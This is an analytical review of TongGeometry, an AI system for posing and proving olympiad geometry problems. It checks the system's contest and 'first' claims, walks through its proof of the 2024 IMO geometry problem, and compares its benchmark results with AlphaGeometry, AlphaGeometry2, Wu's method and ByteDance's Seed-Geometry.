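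Zhang and colleagues call the exam a qualifying competition for the Chinese national team, which is true in the sense that it is a step towards selection. The heading on the exam sheet reads more modestly: it is the second paper of the Beijing division's 预赛, or preliminary round. Students who did well still faced further rounds before the team of six was chosen.

Even so, the people who set a serious exam for strong students read four machine-made problems and thought one was good enough to use. Most published machine-made mathematics has never been through that kind of selection.

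### What "shortlisted" meant in the United States

The American contest is the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, or USEMO. According to its own page, *US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, it is a proof-based competition open to all middle and high school students in the US, with problems meant to be about as hard as the IMO's. It is held online, largely on an honor system. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the official USA Mathematical Olympiad, doesn't sponsor it. "Ersatz" means "substitute", but Yang's report mistranslates the name as 美国精英奥赛, "American elite olympiad".

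The preprint includes an email about the six proposals from Chen, who directs the contest, to Zhang Chi. Chen wrote of the fourth and fifth problems, "I will try p4 + p5 and see how it goes," and returned the other four to the team. The team calls these two problems "shortlisted", meaning that Chen was sending them to a small review panel, which would take about two months to decide. The list already had plenty of hard geometry problems, so Chen warned of "some competition, but you might get lucky". Chen also mentioned having edited the statements of the last three problems "a lot", including both shortlisted ones.

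A shortlisted problem is a candidate for the exam. The USEMO (2024) exam, held on 26 and 27 October, has two geometry problems, numbers 3 and 5. One has an incenter and two 45-degree angles, and the other asks for a point where two circles touch. Neither matches any of the team's six proposals.

Getting onto the shortlist is an achievement, but a fairly common one. In a report on the following year's contest, *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, Chen (2025) thanks about twenty people who had at least one problem on the shortlist for the six-question exam. None of TongGeometry's authors is among them, so there is no sign that their two problems were held over for 2025.

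Competitions used one of the ten problems and considered two others. Zhang and colleagues report this accurately in the body of the preprint, but in the abstract they count all three as "selected in real competitions" and say that the problems earned places in a Chinese qualifying exam "or a top civil olympiad". The USEMO paper had been public for seven weeks when they posted the preprint on 14 December 2024.

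In the journal abstract, Zhang and colleagues repeat the mistake more plainly, describing three discoveries as "appearing in" the Chinese exam and a top civil olympiad in the USA. No TongGeometry problem appeared in the 2024 USEMO.

The press's errors are unsurprising given the abstract's wording. Xinhua's English text, which China Daily ran, went further than the abstract and placed all three problems in the "2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad (Beijing District)". Both the number and the contest are wrong. The Chinese Mathematical Olympiad is the national final, which is later and much harder than a Beijing preliminary.

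The CoRe Lab at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence sponsored the 2024 USEMO, according to the contest's page and exam paper. Readers of the paper might have liked to know this, since the institute is one of the two behind TongGeometry and the team declares no competing interests.

Nothing suggests that the money influenced the selection. Chen turned down four of the six problems straight away, and the exam used neither of the others. But the team cites the contest's interest in its problems as evidence of their quality, so it should mention that one of its institutions helps to pay for the contest.

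### Was it the first?

Yang claimed two firsts for TongGeometry: posing as well as solving problems, and getting AI-made problems into a high-level human contest.

The contest claim is easier to test, and GeoGen is a counterexample to it. Bak finished GeoGen in 2020 as a master's project. Like TongGeometry, it starts with a simple figure and keeps adding objects. To check whether a relation holds in a figure, it draws several random versions and measures them. If the relation holds in all of them, it is almost certainly a theorem.

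GeoGen also contains a small prover, but uses it in nearly the opposite way from TongGeometry, which keeps a theorem only if it has a proof. GeoGen looks for theorems that its prover can't prove and discards the rest as too easy.

GeoGen's problems reached competitions well before the Beijing preliminary of 2024. The 2020 shortlist for the IMO, the top mathematics contest for school students, included a problem exactly as the program had produced it. The Iranian Geometry Olympiad in 2020 and the Czech-Polish-Slovak Match in 2021 each used one unchanged. Bak also used the program in creating Problem 4 of the 2022 IMO.

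Like GeoGen, the part of TongGeometry that invents problems has no neural network. It is a search with rules, statistics and a buffer, and TongGeometry's language models did not contribute to the ten proposals. If GeoGen's problems don't count as AI-made because it has no neural network, it is hard to see why TongGeometry's should.

The team has a better case on posing and solving problems together. In the supplement to the preprint, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge GeoGen as the only known program that could propose olympiad geometry problems automatically, but describe it as a "theorem guesser". That description is fair, because GeoGen can establish with near certainty that a relation holds without showing why, and people had to supply the proofs of its best problems.

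Earlier programs posed simpler problems. Alvin, Gulwani and colleagues (2014) describe one in *Synthesis of Geometry Proof Problems* that generates proof problems like those in high-school textbooks. It generated an average of about 443 problems per figure from 110 textbook figures. A person had to supply each figure, and they call the method semi-automated.

Trinh and colleagues describe DeepMind's AlphaGeometry as a theorem prover, but the program that generated its training data also posed problems and proved them. In that sense, AlphaGeometry could already do both in January 2024.

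AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry differ mostly in purpose. TongGeometry's search aims for problems that people would want to solve, and its team checked whether they did by submitting problems to contests, which AlphaGeometry's builders did not do. News coverage described AlphaGeometry as a "passive solver", which obscured how much the two methods have in common.

The remaining competitor, AIPS, also came from BIGAI. Wei and colleagues posted their paper on it in June 2024, six months before the TongGeometry preprint. AIPS generated 191,643 inequalities in eight hours and proved them. It solved ten of the 20 olympiad inequalities in a test. The team had three national olympiad medalists assess ten of the inequalities it generated, and one appeared in what the abstract calls "a major city's 2024 Mathematical Olympiad". Wang Wei of BIGAI is an author of both papers, and Wei and colleagues thank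 Zhang Chi and Song Jiajun for discussions.

The city may well be Beijing, though this is a guess. The exam that contains TongGeometry's problem begins with a symmetric inequality in three positive numbers, the kind of problem AIPS produces. If this is the AIPS problem used in the city's contest, two BIGAI programs generated half of that exam's questions. Either way, AIPS was posing and solving olympiad problems, and one of its problems had appeared in a contest, before TongGeometry became public.

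The table shows how the four programs compare.

| Program | Year | Subject | Proves what it poses? | Use in contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGen | 2020 | Geometry | Only easy theorems, which it discards | Several, including work toward an IMO problem |
| AlphaGeometry | January 2024 | Geometry | Yes, as training data | None offered |
| AIPS | June 2024 | Inequalities | Yes | One, in a city olympiad |
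| TongGeometry | December 2024 | Geometry | Yes | One, in a Beijing preliminary |

TongGeometry still has a narrow claim to be first. It is the first program known to have invented olympiad geometry problems, proved them itself and had one of them set in a contest. The claim has to be this specific because AIPS did not work on geometry, GeoGen did not prove its own problems, and AlphaGeometry is not known to have had a problem set in a contest.

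## How the system solves problems, and which problems it can read

TongGeometry uses its two language models when given a problem to solve. The geometry problem from the 2024 IMO is a good example to follow, because the preprint's supplement contains two complete machine proofs of it.

In triangle ABC, AB is the shortest side and BC the longest, and I is the center of the inscribed circle. X is the point on BC, different from C, where the line through X parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle. Y is the point on BC, different from B, where the line through Y parallel to AB also touches it. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The problem is to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees. In the triangle with sides 13, 20 and 21 from the earlier incenter example, they are about 151 and 29 degrees.

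### Translating the question

TongGeometry can't read the paragraph above. Someone first has to turn it into a list of constructions that a program can carry out in order.

Most of this problem translates easily, but X and Y are harder. The problem defines X only by a condition on a line, and a program can't draw that line without first having the point where it touches the circle. One way around this is to drop a perpendicular from I to AC, meeting it at E, and then extend EI through I by its own length to a point e on the far side of the circle. The line through e parallel to AC touches the circle at e and meets BC at X. The same construction with AB uses points F and f to give Y.

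The problem doesn't name any of these four points, but both machine proofs treat them as part of the figure from the start, so whoever translated the problem presumably added them. They show that translating a problem can take some geometry, even though they aren't the key to the solution. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe in the preprint that people who set problems often hide a simple construction behind a condition, partly to make the problem harder.

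The goal needs rewording too. Chervonyi and colleagues extended AlphaGeometry's language to express sums of angles and lengths, and they mention this problem as one that needed the extension. Zhang and colleagues avoid the sum by using full angles. A full angle is the turn that takes one line onto another, ignoring direction along the lines, so a turn of 180 degrees counts as zero. In the example, the turn from line IK to line IL is 151 degrees counterclockwise. This is the same full angle as 29 degrees clockwise, which is the turn from PX to PY, so the goal becomes a single equation, ∠KIL = ∠XPY.

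### Suggesting, ranking and trying

The deductive database first derives facts until no new ones follow, a state called closure. If the goal is among those facts, the system never uses the language models. For this problem the goal evidently wasn't among them, since both proofs add a point.

In the journal version by Zhang and colleagues, the policy model then guesses what to add to the figure, proposing 256 candidate constructions. The value model estimates how many steps would remain after each one. The system ranks the candidates by that estimate and tries the best 64, adding each to the figure and running the database again. If the goal still doesn't appear, the policy model suggests further additions to the enlarged figures, and the cycle repeats until the system finds the goal or reaches its limit on steps.

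Reaching the limit says nothing about whether the statement is true. The system may simply have missed the right point.

Both models learned from the triplets the search had stored. If a problem's proof needs three auxiliary constructions, the policy model can learn which one to add next, and the value model can learn that three steps remain at the start, two after the first construction, and so on.

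TongGeometry has a separate value model because a probable construction isn't always useful. A language model attaches a probability to each of its suggestions, and earlier provers often used that to decide what to try first. But midpoints, for example, are common in geometry proofs, so a model may readily propose them in figures where they don't help. Programs that play Go had shown the benefit of pairing a model that suggests moves with one that evaluates positions, and Zhang and colleagues cite them as an inspiration for work on theorem proving. They say the value model was important in solving what they consider the two hardest problems in IMO-AG-30, the sixth problems of 2000 and 2008.

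A system needs so many candidates because the right construction is often in the language model's output but not at the top. Chervonyi and colleagues at DeepMind tested their models on 26 IMO problems that require auxiliary constructions. Without tree search, the models solved two problems using only the most probable output and nine using 32 varied samples.

### The point Z

In the shorter proof of the 2024 problem, the successful suggestion is `Z = ExtendEqual(A, I)`, which extends AI through I by its own length. I is then the midpoint of AZ. The 33 lines that follow come down to these steps:

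1. Triangles AFI and ZfI are congruent, because they have two equal sides and an equal angle between them. The angle at F is a right angle, so the angle at f is too, and Z lies on the line that touches the circle at f. This is the line through Y. In the same way, Z lies on the line through X that touches the circle at e.
2. ZY is parallel to AB, so it makes an angle with AP equal to half the angle at A. Angle PCY is also half the angle at A, because P is on the circle through A, B and C. So C, P, Y and Z lie on one circle. The same argument puts B, P, X and Z on another.
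3. K is the midpoint of AC and I is the midpoint of AZ, so triangle AKI is a half-size copy of triangle ACZ. This gives ∠AIK = ∠AZC. Similarly, ∠AIL = ∠AZB.
4. The two circles carry these angles down to the side BC, giving ∠AIK = ∠PYX and ∠AIL = ∠PXY.
5. Together, these two equations give ∠KIL = ∠XPY.

Z is a good choice because it makes the two midpoints unnecessary. Triangle ZCB is triangle IKL enlarged by a factor of two from A, so the angle at Z, where the two tangents also meet, can replace the angle at I. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, labels the same point T and calls it "the most important point to add". The first official solution, in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024), also uses this point.

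AlphaGeometry2 solved the problem by adding another point, the foot of the perpendicular from A to the line BI, which leads to a different proof based on similar triangles. Because several constructions work, a search like TongGeometry's has a better chance of finding one.

How the system describes a point also affects the length of the proof. TongGeometry's second proof adds the same Z, but defines it as the intersection of the two touching lines, Xe and Yf. The first description of Z directly gave the fact that I is the midpoint of AZ. The second proof has to establish it, and does so only at line 27 of 46.

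Zhang and colleagues asked Xianbang Wang, a gold medalist at the 2024 IMO, to assess both proofs, and Wang judged them correct. This check is useful because a person can see whether the formal version of the problem matches the question. Joseph Myers, chair of that year's IMO problem selection committee, gave AlphaGeometry2's proof the full seven points in a more formal test.

### Chasing angles without algebra

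Geometers call an argument like steps 2 to 5 angle chasing. AlphaGeometry's engine does part of this work with a separate algebra module, which writes linear equations for angles and lengths and combines the equations by elimination. TongGeometry has no such module and uses only its deductive database.

The last line of the shorter proof shows how a rule can replace the algebra. The database already has two facts, ∠AIK = ∠PYX and ∠AIL = ∠PXY. Let d(AI) stand for the direction of the line AI, measured as an angle from the horizontal, and likewise for the other lines. An algebra module would write the two facts as

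d(IK) − d(AI) = d(XY) − d(PY)

d(IL) − d(AI) = d(XY) − d(PX)

and subtract the first from the second to get

d(IL) − d(IK) = d(PY) − d(PX),

which is the goal, ∠KIL = ∠XPY. As with all full angles, multiples of 180 degrees don't count.

TongGeometry's proof reaches the conclusion in one step, citing only the two facts. They share the line AI on one side and the line XY on the other. Whenever two angle facts overlap this way, the shared lines cancel and the remaining ones give a third fact. A rule can include that subtraction, so the program only has to recognize the pattern.

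Many of the other steps are even simpler. Line 15, for example, gives ∠AZf = ∠PCY because the database records both as equal to ∠FEe, an angle inside the small circle. This step needs no addition or subtraction.

The disadvantage of fixed rules is that they find only the combinations of equations that someone has written a rule for, while elimination can combine any number of equations at once. The rules could miss a fact that depends on adding up five angles with no useful intermediate result. This doesn't seem to happen often enough to matter much, since TongGeometry's database alone solves more IMO problems than the original AlphaGeometry's database and algebra module combined. Proofs built from such rules are also easier to read, because each line is a step that a student might write.

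### Had the models seen the problem before?

Zhang and colleagues give two accounts of the 2024 problem that don't fit together well. In the journal article, they say that it came after training. In the preprint, they called it "a relatively new problem without many documented solutions" at the time of training, which implies that it was already public and that some solutions existed.

The dates are consistent with either possibility. The IMO took place from 10 to 22 July 2024, and Chen's notes, which include a full solution using the same point, are dated 26 July. If the team trained its models in the autumn, that solution was already online.

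Even so, the models are unlikely to have memorized it, since they trained on generated problems rather than published solutions. The ready-made language model that the preprint cites as a starting point dates from January 2024, six months before the contest. The journal's wording is clearer than the preprint's, but the result looks sound under both.

The 2025 problem is a simpler case. In Art of Problem Solving's *2025 IMO Problems/Problem 2*, a smaller circle with center M and a larger one with center N meet at A and B. The line MN meets the smaller circle at C and the larger one at D, with C, M, N and D in that order. P is the center of the circle through A, C and D. The line AP meets the smaller circle again at E and the larger one at F. H is the point where the altitudes of triangle PMN meet. The task is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP touches the circle through B, E and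 F.

For example, let M be (−5, 0), N be (9, 0) and A be (0, 12), so the circles have radii 13 and 15. The circle through B, E and F has its center at (2, −12.25) and a radius of about 2.02, and the line through H is exactly that distance from the center.

Zhang and colleagues report in the journal that TongGeometry solved this problem by deduction alone, without any auxiliary point, so the answer cannot have come from a language model's memory. Although the problem looks hard, it tested only the system's deduction rules, not its ability to find a missing point.

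The phrase "without any auxiliary point" applies to the translated problem. The original question is about a line touching a circle, but it doesn't name the circle's center or the point of contact. A language whose facts are about named points would probably need at least one of them to state the goal. The translator adds such points, as it did with e and f in the 2024 problem, so they don't count as the system's additions.

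### What the drawing supplies

With full angles, one argument can cover several arrangements of the points, but the program still needs the points' positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal that the system relies on an accurate diagram for these.

The 2024 proof relies on the diagram to show that P and Z are different points. Step 2 puts C, P, Y and Z on one circle, which is only informative if P and Z are different. They coincide when AB and AC add up to twice BC, as in a triangle with AB = 13, AC = 15 and BC = 14. The problem rules this out by making BC the longest side. The official International Mathematical Olympiad solution proves near the start that Z lies between A and P. TongGeometry's 33-line proof has no such step because Z and P are visibly apart in the drawing.

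The contest's problem selection committee knew about this difficulty. It added the condition AB < AC < BC to reduce the number of cases, and noted that the case where P and Z coincide needs extra care.

The machine proof has a similar gap at the end. If two full angles are equal, the ordinary angles are either equal or add up to 180 degrees, depending on the position of the points. Chen closes the gap by noting that B, X, Y and C lie on the line in that order and that Z and A are on opposite sides of BC. Zhang and colleagues state that the two versions of the goal are equivalent, which is true for the triangles in the problem, but the machine proof stops at the full angles.

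Neither omission makes the proof wrong, and people who write geometry solutions often read such things off a figure too. But a diagram that is badly drawn or happens to show a special case could mislead the system without its rules catching the error. AlphaGeometry2 addresses part of this problem by including diagram checks as separate statements in its proofs, for example that two points are distinct or that two triangles run in the same clockwise direction.

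### Several new points at once

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge in the preprint that their models "still fall short in sequentially constructing a series of interrelated actions" and fail on problems that need several new points.

Problem 3 of the 2014 IMO gives an example of a linked series. AlphaGeometry2's proof adds four points, each the reflection of an existing point in a line. Two of them create a pair of circles, the other two help create a third circle, and the proof depends on them all. The first reflection alone may show little sign of progress, but the value model has to rate the figure with that point as closer to a proof than the figure without it.

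Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Examples become exponentially rarer as the number of steps grows. If each further point made an example ten times as rare, there would be a thousand one-point examples for every four-point one, and the models would have the fewest training examples for the problems where they need guidance most.

TongGeometry is good at finding a single missing point, as the 2024 proof shows, but less good at planning a group of them. Zhang Chi and Zhu Yixin didn't mention this weakness to the press. It affects the central claim about the system, that it can find missing points.

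### Does it solve "all" IMO geometry problems?

The authors' own figures rule out Xinhua's claim, which China Daily repeated, that TongGeometry can solve all IMO geometry problems from 2000 onward.

In the journal article, Zhang and colleagues count 43 geometry problems at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. They exclude five and treat the remaining 38 as Euclidean problems of the kind the system is meant for. The system's problem language can express only 33 of those 38, so nobody can enter the other five.

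| IMO geometry problems, 2000–2024 | Number | Share of all 43 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted by the authors | 43 | 100% |
| Excluded as outside the system's subject | 5 | 12% |
| Euclidean, but not expressible in its language | 5 | 12% |
| Expressible in its language | 33 | 77% |

TongGeometry can't read ten of the 43 problems, nearly one in four, so it would miss them even if it solved all the rest. The authors can reasonably exclude five of these because the system was never designed for them, which raises coverage to 87%. But Xinhua wrote "all" without mentioning any exclusions, and 87% still falls short of that claim.

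Expressing a problem is also only the first step towards solving it. The perfect score Xinhua meant comes from IMO-AG-30, which leaves out both geometry problems from 2023. The 2024 and 2025 proofs add to that record, but they don't cover the problems missing from earlier years.

Chervonyi and colleagues at DeepMind use a slightly different set of problems. They count 45 geometry problems for the same 25 years but list them as 50, because their notation splits some in two. Their comparison of systems gives no result for TongGeometry on this fuller set. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50. Six of the eight it missed involved inequalities or an unspecified number of points, which its language couldn't express.

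Some problems are hard to translate because of how they are worded. Problem 3 of the 2013 IMO involves a triangle and a circle constructed from it. Contestants must prove that if the circle's center lies on the circle through the triangle's corners, the triangle has a right angle. A program that draws step by step has to start with a triangle, but almost any triangle it picks will break the condition. To pick a suitable one, it would have to be given the answer in advance or find the triangle by numerical trial. AlphaGeometry2 has an automatic method for drawing such figures, and DeepMind's team has also used its Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues call that translation "an underexplored issue", and they did it themselves in their tests.

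## Whether it beat AlphaGeometry and other rivals

TongGeometry comfortably beat the original AlphaGeometry. It tied on one test set with AlphaGeometry2, which the news reports left out. It has no published score on a fuller test set, where two other Chinese systems had outscored AlphaGeometry2 before TongGeometry made the news.

### The experiment

The comparison in the press comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tested TongGeometry, AlphaGeometry and two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They also ran TongGeometry without its value model, and each geometry system's rules without a language model. Every system had 90 minutes per problem, the same average time as IMO contestants, who get four and a half hours for three problems.

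TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry use different problem languages, so the team translated each problem into both. GPT-4o and o1-preview received the original wording.

| Solver | IMO-AG-30 (30 problems) | MO-TG-225 (225 problems) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry, rules and algebra only | 14 | 74 |
| Average honorable mention | 14.3 | – |
| Average IMO contestant | 15.2 | – |
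| TongGeometry, rules only | 18 | 101 |
| Average bronze medalist | 19.3 | – |
| Average silver medalist | 22.9 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 | – |
| TongGeometry without the value model | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

The human averages come from Trinh and colleagues, who assembled IMO-AG-30 for AlphaGeometry. The IMO marks each problem out of seven, and they counted six marks, for example, as six-sevenths of a solved problem. A program gets credit only for complete proofs, so it needs 26 of them to beat the average gold medalist. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, and TongGeometry solved all 30.

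No such averages exist for MO-TG-225, because its problems come from many different contests. TongGeometry solved 81% of them and AlphaGeometry 45%.

GPT-4o and o1-preview solved none of the IMO problems, and their few successes on the larger set were partly due to lenient marking. When the problem was a well-known theorem, such as the one about the Euler line (which passes through several of a triangle's centers), the models often assumed the theorem instead of proving it, and Zhang and colleagues accepted those answers.

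The zeros were accurate for their time. Chervonyi and colleagues at DeepMind also report zero out of 30 for OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini. But both OpenAI models in the experiment date from 2024, and much stronger ones had replaced them well before January 2026.

### Where the lead came from

Most of TongGeometry's five-problem lead over AlphaGeometry on IMO-AG-30 came from better rules. In the rules-only rows, TongGeometry solved four more problems than AlphaGeometry, and adding each system's language models widened the lead by one.

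On MO-TG-225, by contrast, most of TongGeometry's 81-problem lead comes from the language models, which account for 54 problems, while the rules account for 27. The next table shows how many problems each system solved with a language model's help after the rules alone had failed.

| System and test set | Unsolved by rules alone | Then solved with a language model | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TongGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
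| AlphaGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| TongGeometry, MO-TG-225 | 124 | 82 | 66% |
| AlphaGeometry, MO-TG-225 | 151 | 28 | 19% |

Zhang and colleagues take the results on the larger set, MO-TG-225, as evidence that TongGeometry uses its neural models more effectively. They may be right, but AlphaGeometry's language model helped solve more than two-thirds of the leftover problems on the smaller set and fewer than one-fifth on MO-TG-225. This suggests that something about MO-TG-225 doesn't suit AlphaGeometry.

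The value model contributes little by comparison. It adds two solved problems on the IMO set and six on the larger one, and TongGeometry would still have beaten the average gold medalist without it. The team says the value model can "squeeze out the last bit of performance".

TongGeometry's rules look strong even compared with those of AlphaGeometry2, which solve 15 of the 30 IMO problems without a language model. But each team translated the problems itself, and a translator who adds extra points to the figure, as someone did for the 2024 IMO problem, could help a rule engine solve another problem or two.

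### Each system had a home test

The IMO-AG-30 test favors AlphaGeometry because it contains only problems that fit AlphaGeometry's language. TongGeometry's perfect score on this rival's test is the most convincing result in the paper.

MO-TG-225 favors TongGeometry because Zhang and colleagues chose the problems and wrote them in TongGeometry's language, so TongGeometry could attempt all of them. AlphaGeometry's language covers 66% of IMO geometry problems. If it covered the same share of this set, AlphaGeometry could not have attempted about 76 of the 225 problems, which is more than half of the 123 it failed to solve. The true share may be quite different, but some handicap of this kind would help to explain the drop from 69% to 19%.

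Zhang and colleagues write that they selected the set's 225 problems "from our pool of 196 examples", but the pool is smaller than the set. The most likely explanation is that they split some problems into parts. A problem that requires a proof in both directions, for example, can become two formal statements. DeepMind's team turned 45 IMO problems into 50 in this way. At the same rate, 196 problems would become about 218, close to 225.

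The pool raises a more serious question, because its statistics on how often each kind of figure appears also guided TongGeometry's search for training problems. The test problems weren't in the training data, but TongGeometry's language models learned from problems that a program had generated to resemble them. AlphaGeometry trained on random figures, without this help.

The guidance probably drew on problems in IMO-AG-30 too. The pool includes 44 IMO problems, which is close to the number of geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024 (43 by the TongGeometry team's count, 45 by DeepMind's). If the 44 come mainly from those years, the pool contains nearly all of IMO-AG-30, but the overlap is smaller if many are older. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* describes its own statistics as covering more than 20 years of problems and calls the approach similar to TongGeometry's, which makes a large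 overlap more likely.

It is hard to judge how much this helped. Counts of how often problem setters use midpoints or tangents reveal far less than the problems or their solutions would. The guidance also can't explain the part of the lead that comes from the rules, since those don't learn from training data. A cleaner experiment would have taken the statistics from half of the pool and tested on the other half. Without that experiment, the 81-problem margin shows that TongGeometry is better than AlphaGeometry on the kind of problems it was prepared for, but the size of its lead on other problems is unknown.

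### DeepMind's criticism of the guidance

Chervonyi and colleagues make a similar objection in their AlphaGeometry2 paper. They say their method starts only from random diagrams, and that this "eliminates the risk of data contamination" (test material leaking into training). They contrast it with "methods like TongGeometry", which "rely on human expertise and existing problem diagrams to guide and filter data ...". They add that random diagrams let a program find theorems unlike any that people have studied.

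The TongGeometry preprint, released two months earlier, already contains two replies: the training data leaves out the test problems, and guidance is worth having. In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues call AlphaGeometry's data engine "inadequately designed to quantify the space of olympiad geometry" and blame it for AlphaGeometry falling short of the top human standard. They think a program that draws at random spends most of its effort on figures that no olympiad would use.

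DeepMind's description is also a little unfair. TongGeometry takes only statistics from past problems and doesn't use the old diagrams as starting points, so the risk is milder than "contamination" implies.

AlphaGeometry2's developers, like TongGeometry's, looked at the IMO test problems while making design choices. Chervonyi and colleagues used IMO problems that AlphaGeometry had already solved as one of three sets for tracking their language models' progress during training. They also tried different search settings on the IMO problems and reported which solved the most. This is common practice in machine learning, and it didn't put the problems into the training data.

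The later results don't support the argument that random diagrams are needed for a high score, or the argument that they prevent one. AlphaGeometry2 did very well with random diagrams, and ByteDance did slightly better with statistics from past contests.

### Was it the first to surpass gold medalists?

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues say that TongGeometry became "the first to surpass an average IMO gold medalist". Eight months earlier, another team had published a score higher than the average gold medalist's 25.9 on the same 30 problems.

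*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) revived a technique that the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. Wu's method turns geometry into algebra by giving every point coordinates and writing each of the problem's conditions, and its conclusion, as a polynomial equation. It then arranges the conditions so that each one brings in a new unknown, and divides the conclusion by them one after another. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps in special cases such as two points coinciding.

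A simple example is the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a third point at (u, x). The condition that this point is on the circle is

u² + x² − 1 = 0.

The lines from it to the two ends are perpendicular if

(u + 1)(u − 1) + x² = 0.

Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so the remainder is zero and the theorem holds. The procedure is the same for an olympiad problem, but the polynomials are far longer. It doesn't require auxiliary points, which AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry use language models to find.

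Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved only ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues ran it again with different software and solved 15, even though the software couldn't express four of the problems. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on an ordinary laptop, and the other took three minutes. When the method didn't succeed quickly, the laptop usually ran out of memory.

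Two of the 15 were among the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Between them, the two programs therefore solved 27 out of 30, which Sinha and colleagues presented as the first AI result above an IMO gold medalist. They also combined Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's rules and algebra, without the language model, and solved 21 problems, three more than TongGeometry's rules solve alone.

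The preprint's reference list doesn't include this work, and its text still lists Wu's method as solving ten problems. The journal article cites a combination of Wu's method and AlphaGeometry that solves two more problems than AlphaGeometry alone. AlphaGeometry solved 25, so the combination solved 27, which contradicts the article's claim that TongGeometry was the first automated system to beat the average gold medalist on this benchmark.

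The 27 is the combined score of two programs, but that is a weak reason to discount it, because someone could package them as one, and TongGeometry itself combines a rule engine with two language models. A better defense is that Wu's proofs are pages of algebra, and a reader learns almost nothing from them about the figure. In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues call them "of limited interest to human readers". TongGeometry may well have been the first published system to pass the gold medalists' average with proofs that a person can follow throughout, and the first with a perfect score. Those firsts are respectable but less striking than the one in the preprint.

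Chervonyi and colleagues dismiss the score of 27 for another reason. In a footnote, they say that Sinha and colleagues reached the gold-medal level only "on a subset of IMO problems", and they claim that AlphaGeometry2 was the first to reach it on the full set. The same objection applies to TongGeometry, which scored 30 out of 30 on the same subset.

### AlphaGeometry2, the missing rival

AlphaGeometry2 was already working when the TongGeometry team was finishing its preprint. At the IMO in July 2024, AlphaGeometry2 found a proof of the geometry problem within 30 seconds. Its benchmark results came out in February 2025, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the peer-reviewed paper in October 2025, three months before TongGeometry's journal article.

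AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 (84%) of the 50 formal statements in IMO-AG-50, DeepMind's set covering all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while AlphaGeometry solved 27 (54%). The average gold medalist scores 40.9 on this set, only about one problem fewer than AlphaGeometry2. AlphaGeometry2's claim to outperform the average gold medalist is still stronger than TongGeometry's, because the set includes even the problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can't express, which count as failures.

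Much of the improvement came from the search. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches at once, each with its own strategy, such as adding one point at a time or several together. The searches share any facts they prove about the original figure. With only one search running, AlphaGeometry2 solved 38 of the 50 problems. On IMO-AG-30, it solved 28 of the 30, the same number as TongGeometry without its value model.

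AlphaGeometry2 can also reason about one point with two names, which the original AlphaGeometry couldn't do. Suppose the task is to prove that X, where lines a and b cross, is on a certain circle. Angles are much easier to handle for a point already known to be on the circle, so the language model suggests a second point, X′, where line a meets the circle. If the system can then use its rules to show that X′ is also on line b, X and X′ must be the same point, and X is on the circle.

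The results table in the AlphaGeometry2 paper gives TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 the same score on IMO-AG-30, 30 out of 30. Chervonyi and colleagues took TongGeometry's scores from its preprint and didn't run the system themselves. The appendix they point to for comparisons with other systems cites AIPS, BIGAI's program for inequalities, but doesn't discuss TongGeometry.

TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 both got full marks on the only test they share, so it can't be used to rank them. But the published figures allow an indirect comparison. AlphaGeometry2 missed eight of the 50 statements, which DeepMind had produced from 45 problems by splitting some in two. None of the eight came from a split problem, so AlphaGeometry2 solved 37 of the 45 whole problems.

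Even if TongGeometry solved all 33 of the IMO problems from those years that its language can express, plus the two extra problems that DeepMind counts, its total would be 35, two fewer than AlphaGeometry2's.

AlphaGeometry2 is ahead on IMO geometry overall, mainly because its input language covers more of the problems. Nobody has shown that either system is better on the problems that both can represent. TongGeometry ran on a single consumer graphics card.

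In the journal abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that TongGeometry surpasses the state of the art. That was fair when compared with the published results of December 2024, but by January 2026 it was true only in comparison with the first AlphaGeometry.

### Two stronger Chinese systems

ByteDance's Seed-Geometry builds on TongGeometry, and its results are the closest thing to a test of TongGeometry's approach on the fuller IMO set. In July 2025, *Seed-Prover* reported that Seed-Geometry solved 43 of the 50 problems, one more than AlphaGeometry2.

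Seed-Geometry solved three problems that AlphaGeometry2 had missed (Problem 1 of 2006, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023) but failed on two that AlphaGeometry2 had solved, which left it one ahead. The ByteDance team says those two require calculation, and that AlphaGeometry2's algebra may help with it. TongGeometry has no algebra module either, so it would probably struggle with them too.

The team also claims a lead on the harder geometry problems from the IMO shortlists (the longer lists from which each year's six problems come). It reports that Seed-Geometry solved 22 of 39, against 19 for AlphaGeometry2. But DeepMind had published no result for ten of the 39, and Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those. It therefore solved at most 19 of the other 29, no more than AlphaGeometry2 did. It seems fairer to call the two systems roughly equal than to say Seed-Geometry is ahead.

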